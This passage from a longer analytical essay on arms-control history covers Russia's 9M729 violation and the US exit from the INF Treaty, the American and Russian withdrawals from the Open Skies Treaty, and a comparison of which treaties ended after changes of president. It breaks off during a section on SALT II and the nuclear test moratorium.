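The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, was the main reason for the INF Treaty. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. When the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out and did not return until 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, eventually accepted a complete ban, which he and Ronald Reagan signed on December 8, 1987. According to *The INF Treaty, Russian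 Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, testimony to Congress published by Brookings, the treaty removed the SS-20s that threatened American allies in Europe and Asia, and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that Moscow feared.

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Inspectors from each country made short-notice visits to missile bases, storage sites and repair plants that the treaty listed, and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in the other country. These inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. The ban had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on satellites and other remote sensors to check the other's compliance.

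The rules for deciding which missiles were banned became important later. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in tests, so a missile that flew beyond 5,500 kilometers even once generally counted as intercontinental and was not banned. A cruise missile's range was the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, which is hard to judge from a single flight. If one missile of a type was banned, all missiles of that type were banned. The treaty also let countries test sea- or air-launched cruise missiles from land, but only from a fixed launcher used solely for tests.

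### Russia's complaints and the 9M729

Russia began to question the treaty in the mid-2000s. In 2005 its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about a possible Russian withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of posts by weapons experts. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted missiles the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, none of which the treaty bound. That year Vladimir Putin also threatened to leave over American plans to put missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic.

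Some of the Russian resentment of the treaty was older. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* notes that Russian officers still regretted giving up the SS-23 Oka, which Gorbachev had agreed to destroy although its operational range was below 500 kilometers. In October 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

Russia could have withdrawn lawfully. The spread of missiles among its neighbors was closely related to the treaty's subject, and the supreme interests clause let Russia decide whether that was serious enough to justify leaving. Instead, Russia probably began developing a banned missile, the 9M729, in secret by the middle of the decade. Daniel Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, explained how Russia did this in a November 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty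 Violation*. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia built these missiles. That would explain why Russia did not give notice, since an open withdrawal would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe and left Russia with the blame. A change of government does not explain the violation, because Putin was president when work on the missile probably began and again when it entered service.

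### The Obama administration's response

The tests began in 2008, but the United States did not raise them with Russia until May 2013 or brief its NATO allies until January 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the Senate approved in December 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's head of arms control, replied that analysts had not known until late in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Coats later gave the same account on behalf of a Republican administration, which makes her explanation more credible.

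In July 2014 the State Department published its finding that Russia had violated the treaty, and Obama wrote to Putin proposing talks. American and Russian officials met that September without result. The administration withheld the missile's name and most of its evidence from the public, but it told Russia which companies had built the missile and where it had been tested.

Obama's officials argued that the treaty still served American and allied security and that pressure could bring Russia back into compliance. They had a precedent in the large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the United States detected in 1983 and which broke the ABM Treaty's rule on where such radars could stand. The United States stayed in that treaty and kept complaining, but the Soviet Union stopped building the radar only in 1987, two years after Gorbachev took power, and began to dismantle it in 1990.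 Moscow had no comparable new leader in the 2010s.

The Pentagon also studied military responses, including new American missiles with ranges the treaty banned. The threat of deploying them might have given Russia a reason to comply, as the American deployments of 1983 had given the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. But in December 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States was making its military investments whether or not Russia returned to compliance. As the Congressional Research Service observed, Russia would then gain little by giving up the missile.

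Gottemoeller told the same hearing that exposure was restraining Russia, which had not yet begun to deploy the missile. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for settling disputes, which had not met since 2000. The commission met in November but made no progress. Russia began deploying the missile in December, a year after the hearing and a month before Obama left office. At best, his policy had probably only delayed the deployment.

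### From Trump's first policy to the exit

Trump's administration at first continued this policy but put more pressure on Russia. Jim Mattis, his defense secretary, judged in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage and that the aim should be to restore compliance. After a review lasting most of the year, the administration announced its strategy on December 8, 2017, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. It would keep negotiating, penalize the companies that made the Russian missile, and start research on an American equivalent, which the treaty allowed as long as the new missile wasn't flight-tested. The administration promised to drop the penalties and the research if Russia complied, so Russia had more to gain from complying than under McKeon's approach.

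On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. John Bolton, who had become national security adviser in April, took the message to Moscow three days later. The announcement drew "bipartisan and international concern" (Arms Control Association, 2019).

On December 4 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. When Russia did not, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The American suspension meant the six-month notice period no longer protected Russia from American missile tests, although the United States held none until the treaty had ended.

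The administration could have stopped complying without withdrawing. In August 2018, Congress declared in the annual defense act that Russia's breach entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Suspension alone would have let the Pentagon test and build missiles the treaty banned, while leaving the treaty in place for both countries to return to. Trump also withdrew, so a later president who wanted the limits back would need a new treaty.

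Some members of Congress objected but could not stop him. Representatives Adam Smith and Jim Cooper argued that leaving gave Russia a "free pass for violating" the treaty, according to another report by the Congressional Research Service. In November 2018 a group of Democratic senators proposed withholding money for a new missile until the administration named an ally formally willing to host it.

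### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

Russia's account changed as the United States disclosed more. Until late 2017, Russia claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States published the name 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly beyond the treaty's 500-kilometer limit. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometers in a maximum-range test on September 18, 2017. That test did not address the accusation, because Dan Coats, the U.S. director of national intelligence, dated the suspicious flights to 2015 and earlier. He also said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the missile's long flights from a fixed launcher.

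In January 2019 Russia offered to show the 9M729 missile to American officials and demonstrate its range, if the United States would prove that its missile defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. On January 23 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and said the 9M729 was longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials did not attend.

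The Carnegie Moscow Center pointed out that the treaty had never included a detailed procedure for determining a cruise missile's range. This limited the value of Russia's offer, since a short flight could not prove that the missile was unable to fly farther. The center suggested a compromise in which Russia would keep the missiles east of the Ural Mountains and the United States would accept regular inspections of the Romanian launchers. It conceded that Russia could easily move the mobile missiles back.

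Russia made three accusations of its own. Two were that the United States used banned missiles as targets in missile defense tests, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The American answers to these were fairly strong. The treaty allowed old rocket stages for research, and a drone that returns to base after an attack is more like an aircraft than a missile.

Russia's complaint about the launchers had more substance. The American missile defense site in Romania, which began operating in 2016, used a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The State Department replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the launcher did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned system, but noted that the treaty did not require a visible difference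 that would let Russia tell the land and ship versions apart. It thought that doing more to reassure Russia might help the United States politically.

Outside experts struggled to assess the American charge while the evidence was secret. Some suspected a different cruise missile, and others thought Russia had fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. NATO's secretary general said in early October 2018 only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment." NATO fully endorsed the American finding on December 4.

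The best public evidence came from Ukraine seven years later. According to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine has an interest in making that charge, but Reuters also examined pictures of debris marked 9M729 from Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory, and the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis found the parts consistent with that missile. If Russia fired that missile from its own territory, it flew well beyond the 480 kilometers that Ryabkov had given as its maximum range.

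### What had changed by October 2018

Some of the differences between Obama's decision and Trump's came from Russia's behavior, and others from American policy.

| | End of 2016 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The 9M729 | First units deploying | Multiple battalions in service |
| Russia's position | No such missile | The missile exists, but its range is legal |
| NATO's position | Russia should resolve the concerns | A violation is the most plausible assessment |
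| China | Not bound by the treaty | Not bound by the treaty |
| American equivalent | Under study | In research, with none ready |
| American policy | Stay and press Russia to comply | Leave |

The most important change was that Russia deployed the missile. While Russia was only testing it, Obama could argue that the treaty still kept it out of service. By 2018 Russia was fielding the missile while the treaty still barred the United States from fielding similar ones. Any president would have found that imbalance hard to defend indefinitely.

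But Russia's deployment of the missiles does not explain why Trump reversed himself. A senior American general confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017, and the administration took it into account before deciding that December to stay in the treaty. Russia added more missiles over the next ten months, but its position did not otherwise change much.

NATO gave its full endorsement more than six weeks after Trump's announcement, so allied agreement does not explain the decision to leave either. The decision probably helped produce the endorsement. The allies wanted to avoid a public split, and Washington released much more of its evidence in the days before they met.

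China mattered more to Trump's advisers than it had to Obama's. Supporters of withdrawal argued that land-based missiles in Japan or the Philippines would be cheaper to keep in place than ships and less exposed than air bases. Critics replied that the United States could already reach the same targets from the sea and air, and doubted that Asian allies would accept the missiles. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that the missiles would give the United States more military options but warned that using them against targets deep inside China could turn a conventional war nuclear. None of these arguments was new in 2018, and China had been building missiles of the ranges covered by the treaty throughout Obama's presidency.

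Bolton had called for withdrawal in a newspaper article in September 2014, weeks after the United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty. Trump announced the exit about six months after appointing him national security adviser. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) describes Bolton as a simpler explanation for the exit than Russia's violation. The timing supports this, and Trump also left the Iran deal soon after Bolton replaced a more cautious adviser.

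Obama's officials, and Trump's in 2017, treated continued membership as a way to press Russia. Bolton disagreed, and by late 2018 the administration saw membership as a restriction that Russia was exploiting. Five years of failed talks supported that view but did not show that leaving would produce better results. Stephen Rademaker, who had handled arms control under George W. Bush, warned Congress in 2014 that Russia clearly wanted to be rid of the treaty and would welcome an American exit. He thought Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending it.

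A Democratic successor to Obama would probably have stayed in the treaty in 2018, or suspended it while testing an American missile. Either choice would have left the 9M729 in place but kept Russia under some pressure to hide its program and limit its size. Russia could not have openly built other missiles of the same class without admitting that it was breaking the treaty. Russia's violation had already destroyed most of the treaty's value. The change of government in Washington, followed by a change of advisers, probably determined when the treaty ended and which country ended it.

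### Missiles after the treaty

On August 18, 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon used an Mk-41 launcher and said it was configured differently from the one in Romania, but the test showed that an Mk-41 on land could fire a cruise missile, as Russia had argued.

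Putin offered a moratorium that year under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected this almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, as Liang (2025) recounts in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In October 2020 Putin also offered mutual inspections, covering the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and the American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland. Joe Biden's administration told Russia in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss new limits, but broke off the talks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

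Biden's election therefore did not bring the limits back, and the first deployments abroad came under him. In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a mobile launcher that is based on the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. This weakened the critics' claim that no Asian ally would host such missiles, although it happened almost five years after the exit. As with missile defense and the ABM Treaty, the United States gave up the limit long before it had a weapon ready that the limit would have banned.

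In July 2024, the United States and Germany announced that American Tomahawks and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would go to Germany (Judson, *US to send Tomahawks, hypersonics, other long-range fires to Germany*, 2024). In response, Putin threatened to end Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles (Meduza, *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles*, 2025).

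On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the strike as retaliation for Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets in Russia. American officials said the Oreshnik was based on the RS-26, which had already exposed a weakness in the treaty. Russia had tested the RS-26 once to about 5,800 kilometers, so it counted as an intercontinental missile outside the treaty, even though Russia then tested it twice to about 2,000 kilometers.

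In July 2025 American troops took Typhon to Australia for exercises, and the Army also sent its new hypersonic missile there, the first time it had deployed the missile abroad. On August 4 Russia's foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing these deployments and the plans for Germany. Later that month Ryabkov said that the moratorium had never covered development and that Russia had used the time to build "a fairly substantial arsenal," Reuters reported. His statement supports NATO's judgment that the offer was worth little, although the Western deployments Russia complained of were real.

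Putin had announced on August 1 that the Oreshnik was in serial production, and in December Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said the first had arrived in his country. Russia's force of 9M729s seems to have grown more slowly. The United States counted four battalions in 2019, and Liang cites an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists that found a possible fifth.

The American plan for Germany failed after Trump returned to office. By May 2026 Germany could not count on an American Typhon unit or on buying the launchers itself, according to Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) describes a report that attributed the American decision to Pentagon worries about provoking Russia. In July Germany decided to buy Tomahawks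 and station them on its own soil, according to Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that nuclear risks need to be reduced, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). No treaty has replaced the INF limits, and China has never accepted limits on its own missiles in the ranges the INF Treaty covered.

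## The United States and Russia leave the Open Skies Treaty, 2020–2021

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on November 22, 2020, 19 days after Donald Trump lost the presidential election and about two months before Joe Biden took office. Biden had condemned the withdrawal when Trump announced it, but he did not try to reverse it, as he tried and failed to do with the Iran deal. Four months into his term, his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left before the end of 2021. This is the clearest example of a president who had opposed an exit and then let it stand, though the military stakes were lower than in the other four cases because the treaty limited no weapons.

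### How the treaty worked

Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual reconnaissance flights in 1955, and George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002. Each member let the others fly unarmed aircraft over its entire territory. As Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a host could not declare any base off limits and could change or restrict a flight only for weather or safety reasons.

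Quotas set how many flights each member could make and had to accept each year. The United States had a quota of 42, Russia and Belarus shared another 42, and no other member had more than 12. A commission in Vienna distributed the flights each year. It decides by consensus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, so a single member could block the whole distribution.

The treaty allowed still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a type of radar. Members used only the still and video cameras, and they could share the images with one another. They had made 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

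Much of the treaty's value to the United States lay in what it did for other countries. American officials never expected to learn much from the flights, because their satellites took better pictures. In 1993 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee predicted only "marginal direct benefit" to the United States but recommended approval. Most European members had few satellites or none. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out that aircraft can also fly below clouds, and that governments could use the images in diplomacy because they were less secret than satellite pictures. In 2014 members used the flights to monitor the border between Russia and Ukraine. In December 2018, after Russia seized Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies made an extra flight to show support for Ukraine.

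### The complaints and the allies' reply

The Trump administration cited three main Russian violations. Davis also gives Russia's explanations.

| Russian restriction | Russia's explanation | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| No flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, from 2010 | The treaty bars flights that close to a non-member, and Russia recognizes both Georgian regions as independent states | Russia offered in 2018 to lift the ban if Georgia accepted Russian flights, without result |
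| A 500-kilometer limit on flights over Kaliningrad, from 2014 | A Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation | Russia allowed a 505-kilometer flight in February 2020 |
| Refusal of an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise, September 2019 | Flight safety | The United States rejected another time slot, by Russia's account |

The Georgian dispute did the most damage. Georgia banned Russian flights in 2012, and in 2018 the dispute kept members from agreeing on quotas, so there were no regular flights that year. The Kaliningrad limit was a narrower problem, though it covered a heavily armed area between Poland and Lithuania. The United States had retaliated in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases.

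From 2005 to 2017, the State Department's public reports raised serious concerns about Russia's conduct but did not formally find it in violation. The 2018 report was the first to do so, and also the first that the Trump administration had drafted in full. By then the Georgian restriction had been in place for eight years and the Kaliningrad limit for four. The Obama administration's 2016 report had already stated that Russia was still not meeting its obligations. The two administrations described Russia's behavior in similar terms but responded to it differently.

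The espionage argument also predated Trump. In 2015 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the flights had become a critical part of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper wrote that Russia could use the images to target civilian infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, declined to give details but conceded that the practice was "not a violation per se," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

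The argument had some force, because leaving would stop Russian flights over American territory. But a group of retired European commanders and defense ministers noted that Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe by flying over other members' territory, while the United States would lose its flights over Russia.

Ten NATO members and two partner countries said in a joint statement on May 22 that they shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would keep implementing the treaty. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that "withdrawing from a treaty is not the solution" to another party's violations. The Kaliningrad flight in February modestly supports the case for continued pressure on Russia. Davis suggests that Russia may have timed it to influence the American debate. If so, the threat of withdrawal gave the United States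 leverage, which it lost by withdrawing.

Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance within six months, but the offer was too vague for Russia to do much with it. When asked what Russia would have to do, Ford replied that this was "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it."

A Democratic president would almost certainly have kept the United States in the treaty. Biden warned that leaving would increase tensions and the risk of miscalculation. Military officers and some Republicans had criticized the treaty for years, but the Obama administration had heard those criticisms and chosen not to withdraw.

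### The 120-day law

In 2019 the House, anticipating a withdrawal, proposed barring the Pentagon from spending money on leaving the treaty except under certain conditions. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide to leave a treaty. The compromise was section 1234 of the annual defense act, which became law on December 20. It required the secretaries of state and defense to inform Congress at least 120 days before they notified the other treaty members of a withdrawal. They also had to state that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those members. Trump signed the act but wrote that he would follow such provisions only where this was feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers.

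On May 22, 2020, Pompeo and Esper sent Congress both statements, and the administration notified the other treaty members the same day rather than wait. It relied on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch. OLC's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that using a withdrawal clause is part of the president's power to conduct diplomacy and carry out treaties, so Congress can't make the president delay. OLC had given this advice before the notice went out, but it finished the written opinion in September and released it in December, after the exit.

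If the administration had notified Congress on May 22 and waited the required 120 days, Biden would have had the final decision. The administration could have given notice of withdrawal on September 19 at the earliest, and the withdrawal would have taken effect on March 19, 2021, two months into Biden's presidency. He could have revoked the notice and kept the United States in the treaty without Senate approval. To obey the law and still leave before the inauguration, the administration would have had to notify Congress before late March 2020.

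Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, the Democratic chairmen of the House foreign affairs and armed services committees, protested on the day of the notice (Schoenberger, *Engel and Smith Cite Violation of Section 1234 of NDAA*). They had a stronger legal case than the opponents of earlier withdrawals. When Carter ended the Taiwan treaty and Bush left the ABM Treaty, judges could point out that Congress as a body had not acted. This time Congress had passed a law, so the dispute was a direct clash between Congress and the president (Arms Control Wonk, 2020).

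No court settled whether Congress could delay the notice of withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that no court has held that Congress lacks power over treaty withdrawal, and questions whether delaying a diplomatic message amounts to dictating its content. But a lawsuit would have had only six months to succeed before the withdrawal took effect in November.

Congress responded on January 1, 2021, in a defense act that it passed over Trump's veto. The act stated that the administration had not given Congress the required notice, and it required a report on how the country would replace what it had lost by leaving, but it did not restore membership. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) had suggested that the new Congress could affirm that the United States was still a member. That might have worked in American law, but the withdrawal notice to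 the other members had met the treaty's terms, and they had no obvious reason to treat it as void.

In 2023 Congress went further and barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes that law as in tension with the 2020 opinion. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel expects the office to tell Trump that he can ignore the 2023 law.

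### Why Biden did not rejoin

At first, supporters of the treaty had reason to hope that Biden would reverse the withdrawal. He nominated two advocates of the treaty, Bonnie Jenkins and Alexandra Bell, to senior arms control posts, and discussed the withdrawal with Vladimir Putin in their first telephone call. In early February the State Department was still "studying the issues."

Rejoining the treaty would ordinarily have required the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Biden was far short of that. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, identifies two ways around this. Biden could have rejoined without a vote, which would have weakened the Senate's role in future treaties, or he could have declared Trump's withdrawal unlawful.

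On March 31 the State Department told allies in a note that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would "send the wrong message." The department conceded in the note that these violations were not as serious as Russia's breach of the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion*.

Days later the Air Force confirmed that it would retire the country's two observation aircraft and fly them to a scrapyard in Arizona. Reif and Bugos (2021) reported in *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* that it had just spent $41.5 million on new digital cameras for the aircraft and would dispose of those too. The Air Force had canceled the planned replacement aircraft in July 2020, during the notice period. The United States could still rejoin the treaty without its own aircraft, since members could join one another's flights,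 but losing them made a return more expensive and suggested that nobody in charge expected one.

The United States told Russia on May 27, 2021, that it would not rejoin the treaty. The State Department blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance and added that its recent conduct toward Ukraine was "not that of a partner committed to confidence-building," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Russia's massing of troops near Ukraine that spring was new, but Biden already knew about the treaty violations when he condemned the withdrawal a year earlier.

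The exit itself seems to explain Biden's change of position better. In May 2020, staying in the treaty required no decision, and a president could stay while complaining about Kaliningrad. By 2021, rejoining required a vote Biden would probably lose, money for aircraft, and a public gesture toward Russia that his opponents could call a reward for cheating. The treaty's modest value to the United States had justified staying, but it didn't justify taking these steps to rejoin. States often rejoin international organizations they have left, but it is much harder for a US president to rejoin a security treaty with a rival.

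### Russia follows

Russia began setting conditions before the American exit took effect. On November 12, 2020, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, demanded written, legally binding promises that the other members would allow flights over American bases on their territory and would not pass images of Russia to the United States. Russia submitted a formal proposal to the Vienna commission on December 11. Eleven days later it bypassed the commission and gave the members until January 1 to accept. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking, and on January 15 Russia announced that it was starting to withdraw.

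Russia had a real grievance, because it could no longer fly over the United States while America's allies could still fly over Russia, and it did not trust the treaty's existing limits on who could see the images. But it gave the other members little time to address the problem, and it had already stopped making flights.

Russian officials said they could still change course if Washington clearly signaled that it would return, although they refused any special procedure to make that easier. The lower house of parliament voted unanimously to leave on May 19, eight days before the Biden administration said it would not rejoin. Putin signed the law on June 7, Russia gave notice on June 18, and its withdrawal took effect on December 18, 2021. Russia had no change of government during this time. Trump's exit gave Putin a reason to leave and someone to blame, and Biden's decision removed the last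 stated obstacle. After Russia left, the United States had little reason to return, because Russia was the main country it had wanted to fly over.

### The remaining members

Thirty-two states still belong to the treaty. In October 2025 a Belarusian diplomat claimed that the two withdrawals had cut the area it covers by 80 percent, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. The loss was closer to 60 percent of the land area, because Canada remains a member, but Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus.

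The bigger difficulty is that members have few useful places left to fly. Twenty-eight of the 32 now belong to NATO, and NATO members do not use their quotas to observe each other. The other four are Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Ukraine and Belarus. Ukraine cannot fully take part because of the war. Belarus has stayed in but has no observation aircraft of its own, and when it asked Germany and Romania about leasing one, they refused to discuss it.

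The remaining members have kept the system running. Germany bought a specially equipped Airbus A319 and lends it to its partners. It took part in ten observation and training flights in 2024 and twelve in 2025, according to successive editions of the German government's arms control report, published by the Bundestag. The members held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025.

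## What separates the agreements that fell from those that survived

Only the exit from the ABM Treaty, which George W. Bush announced in his first year, closely fits the picture of a new government quickly leaving an agreement it dislikes. The other four exits came at least 16 months after the last change of government in the withdrawing country.

| | ABM Treaty | NPT (North Korea) | Iran nuclear deal | INF Treaty | Open Skies Treaty |
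|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at exit | 30 years | 17 years after North Korea joined | Just under 3 years | 31 years | 28 years |
| Legal form | Treaty | Treaty | Political commitment | Treaty | Treaty |
| From new government to notice | 11 months | 8½ years in Pyongyang, 2 years in Washington | 16 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| Other side in breach? | No | No, but North Korea was | No, according to the IAEA | Yes | Yes, on lesser points |
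| Opponents beforehand | Bush and most Republicans in Congress | None known in public, but North Korea had already given notice in 1993 | Trump and most Republicans in Congress | John Bolton, and Russian officials | Some military officers and Republicans |
| From exit to banned activity | 2 years to the first interceptors | 45 months to the first nuclear test | 3 months to US sanctions, 14 to Iran's first breach | 16 days to a US missile test; Russia had begun earlier | Not applicable: no weapons banned |
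| Anyone rejoined? | No | No | No | No | No |

The agreements ended at very different ages, and four of the five were treaties. The other side had seriously breached only one of them, the INF Treaty.

The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties long before it had a banned weapon ready to deploy. Urgent military need therefore does not explain the timing of the withdrawals, and domestic politics is a more likely explanation.

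### Fourteen changes of party

A simple count shows how often the White House changed parties after each of these agreements was signed. It replaces the NPT with the Agreed Framework of 1994, because the United States never left the NPT and the 2001 change of government in Washington affected North Korea mainly through the Agreed Framework. A change of party counts as fatal if the incoming president left the agreement or, for the Agreed Framework, stopped carrying it out.

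| Agreement | Signed or concluded | Republican to Democrat | Democrat to Republican | Fatal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | 1977, 1993 | 1981, 2001 | 2001 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | 1993, 2009 | 2001, 2017 | 2017 |
| Open Skies Treaty | March 1992 | 1993, 2009 | 2001, 2017 | 2017 |
| Agreed Framework | October 1994 | None | 2001 | 2001 |
| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015 | None | 2017 | 2017 |

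The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each went through four changes of the president's party, and the other two agreements in the table went through one each. Five of these 14 changes ended an agreement, and all five were among the eight in which a Republican replaced a Democrat. None of the six changes from a Republican to a Democrat ended an agreement, and neither did the handovers within a party in 1974 and 1989.

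The choice of starting date matters little. Open Skies did not enter into force until January 2002, and counting from then would drop its first two changes of government, leaving 12 in total, five of them fatal.

All five endings followed a change from a Democratic to a Republican president, but this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If the five endings had been distributed at random among the 14 cases, all five would have followed such a change only about 3 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the 14 cases as independent, and they come from six inaugurations, three in each direction. Two presidents, Bush and Trump, account for all five endings. If two of the six inaugurations were picked at random, both would be Republican one time in five.

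The sample is also biased because it includes only agreements that ended. The count shows what kind of change preceded the exits, but estimating how likely an agreement is to end after an election would also require counting the agreements that survived.

### SALT II, a limit without a ratified treaty

SALT II should have been easy for Ronald Reagan to abandon. He had campaigned against the treaty before becoming president in January 1981, and the United States had never ratified it. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had signed it in June 1979 to cap their countries' long-range missile launchers and bombers, but Carter then asked the Senate not to act on it. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group.

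Reagan observed the SALT II limits for more than five years. In May 1982 he promised not to undercut them if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken its commitment, but he kept to the limits, and in 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them.

Reagan changed course on SALT II on May 27, 1986. In his statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he cited several Soviet violations, including a new missile, the SS-25, that he said the treaty prohibited. He also noted that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. In November 1986 the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles, which took the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,320 launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear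 B-52*.

The weapons the United States would have had to give up probably explain the timing of Reagan's decision better than Soviet violations, which he had been complaining about for two years. The country had stayed within the limits by scrapping aging submarines as it added new weapons. In 1986, Reagan decided to scrap two more because refueling them was not worth the money, and said he would have kept them otherwise. Adding the 131st bomber would have meant giving up further weapons to stay within the limit, and he refused to do that.

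Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, thought Reagan ended the limit to reassure conservatives who were angry that his administration had traded arms for hostages. If Aspin was right, domestic politics helped end the limit without any change of government.

The United States still limited its buildup. Reagan promised not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had. SALT II had lasted for five years after he took office, even though he opposed it, the Soviet Union violated it and it was never ratified.

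### The moratorium on nuclear tests

The American moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted much longer, though no treaty in force requires it. The United States last tested in September 1992. George H. W. Bush signed a law that year halting tests temporarily. Its main provision, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), forbids American tests after September 1996 until another country tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so the law no longer prevents an American test.

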